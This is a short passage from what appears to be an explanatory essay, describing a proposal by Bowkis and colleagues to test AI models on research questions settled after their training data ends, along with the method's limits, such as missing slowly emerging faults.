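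Waiting for later results avoids that last problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers could train a model on checkable work, give it an open question as it stood at that date, and compare its conclusion with what people eventually found. Older models would allow more such questions, because more research has been completed since their training data ended, but they are weaker than the systems people worry about. The test would also include only questions that human researchers settled within a few years, so it would miss faults that appear as slowly as the refrigerants' damage to the ozone layer.
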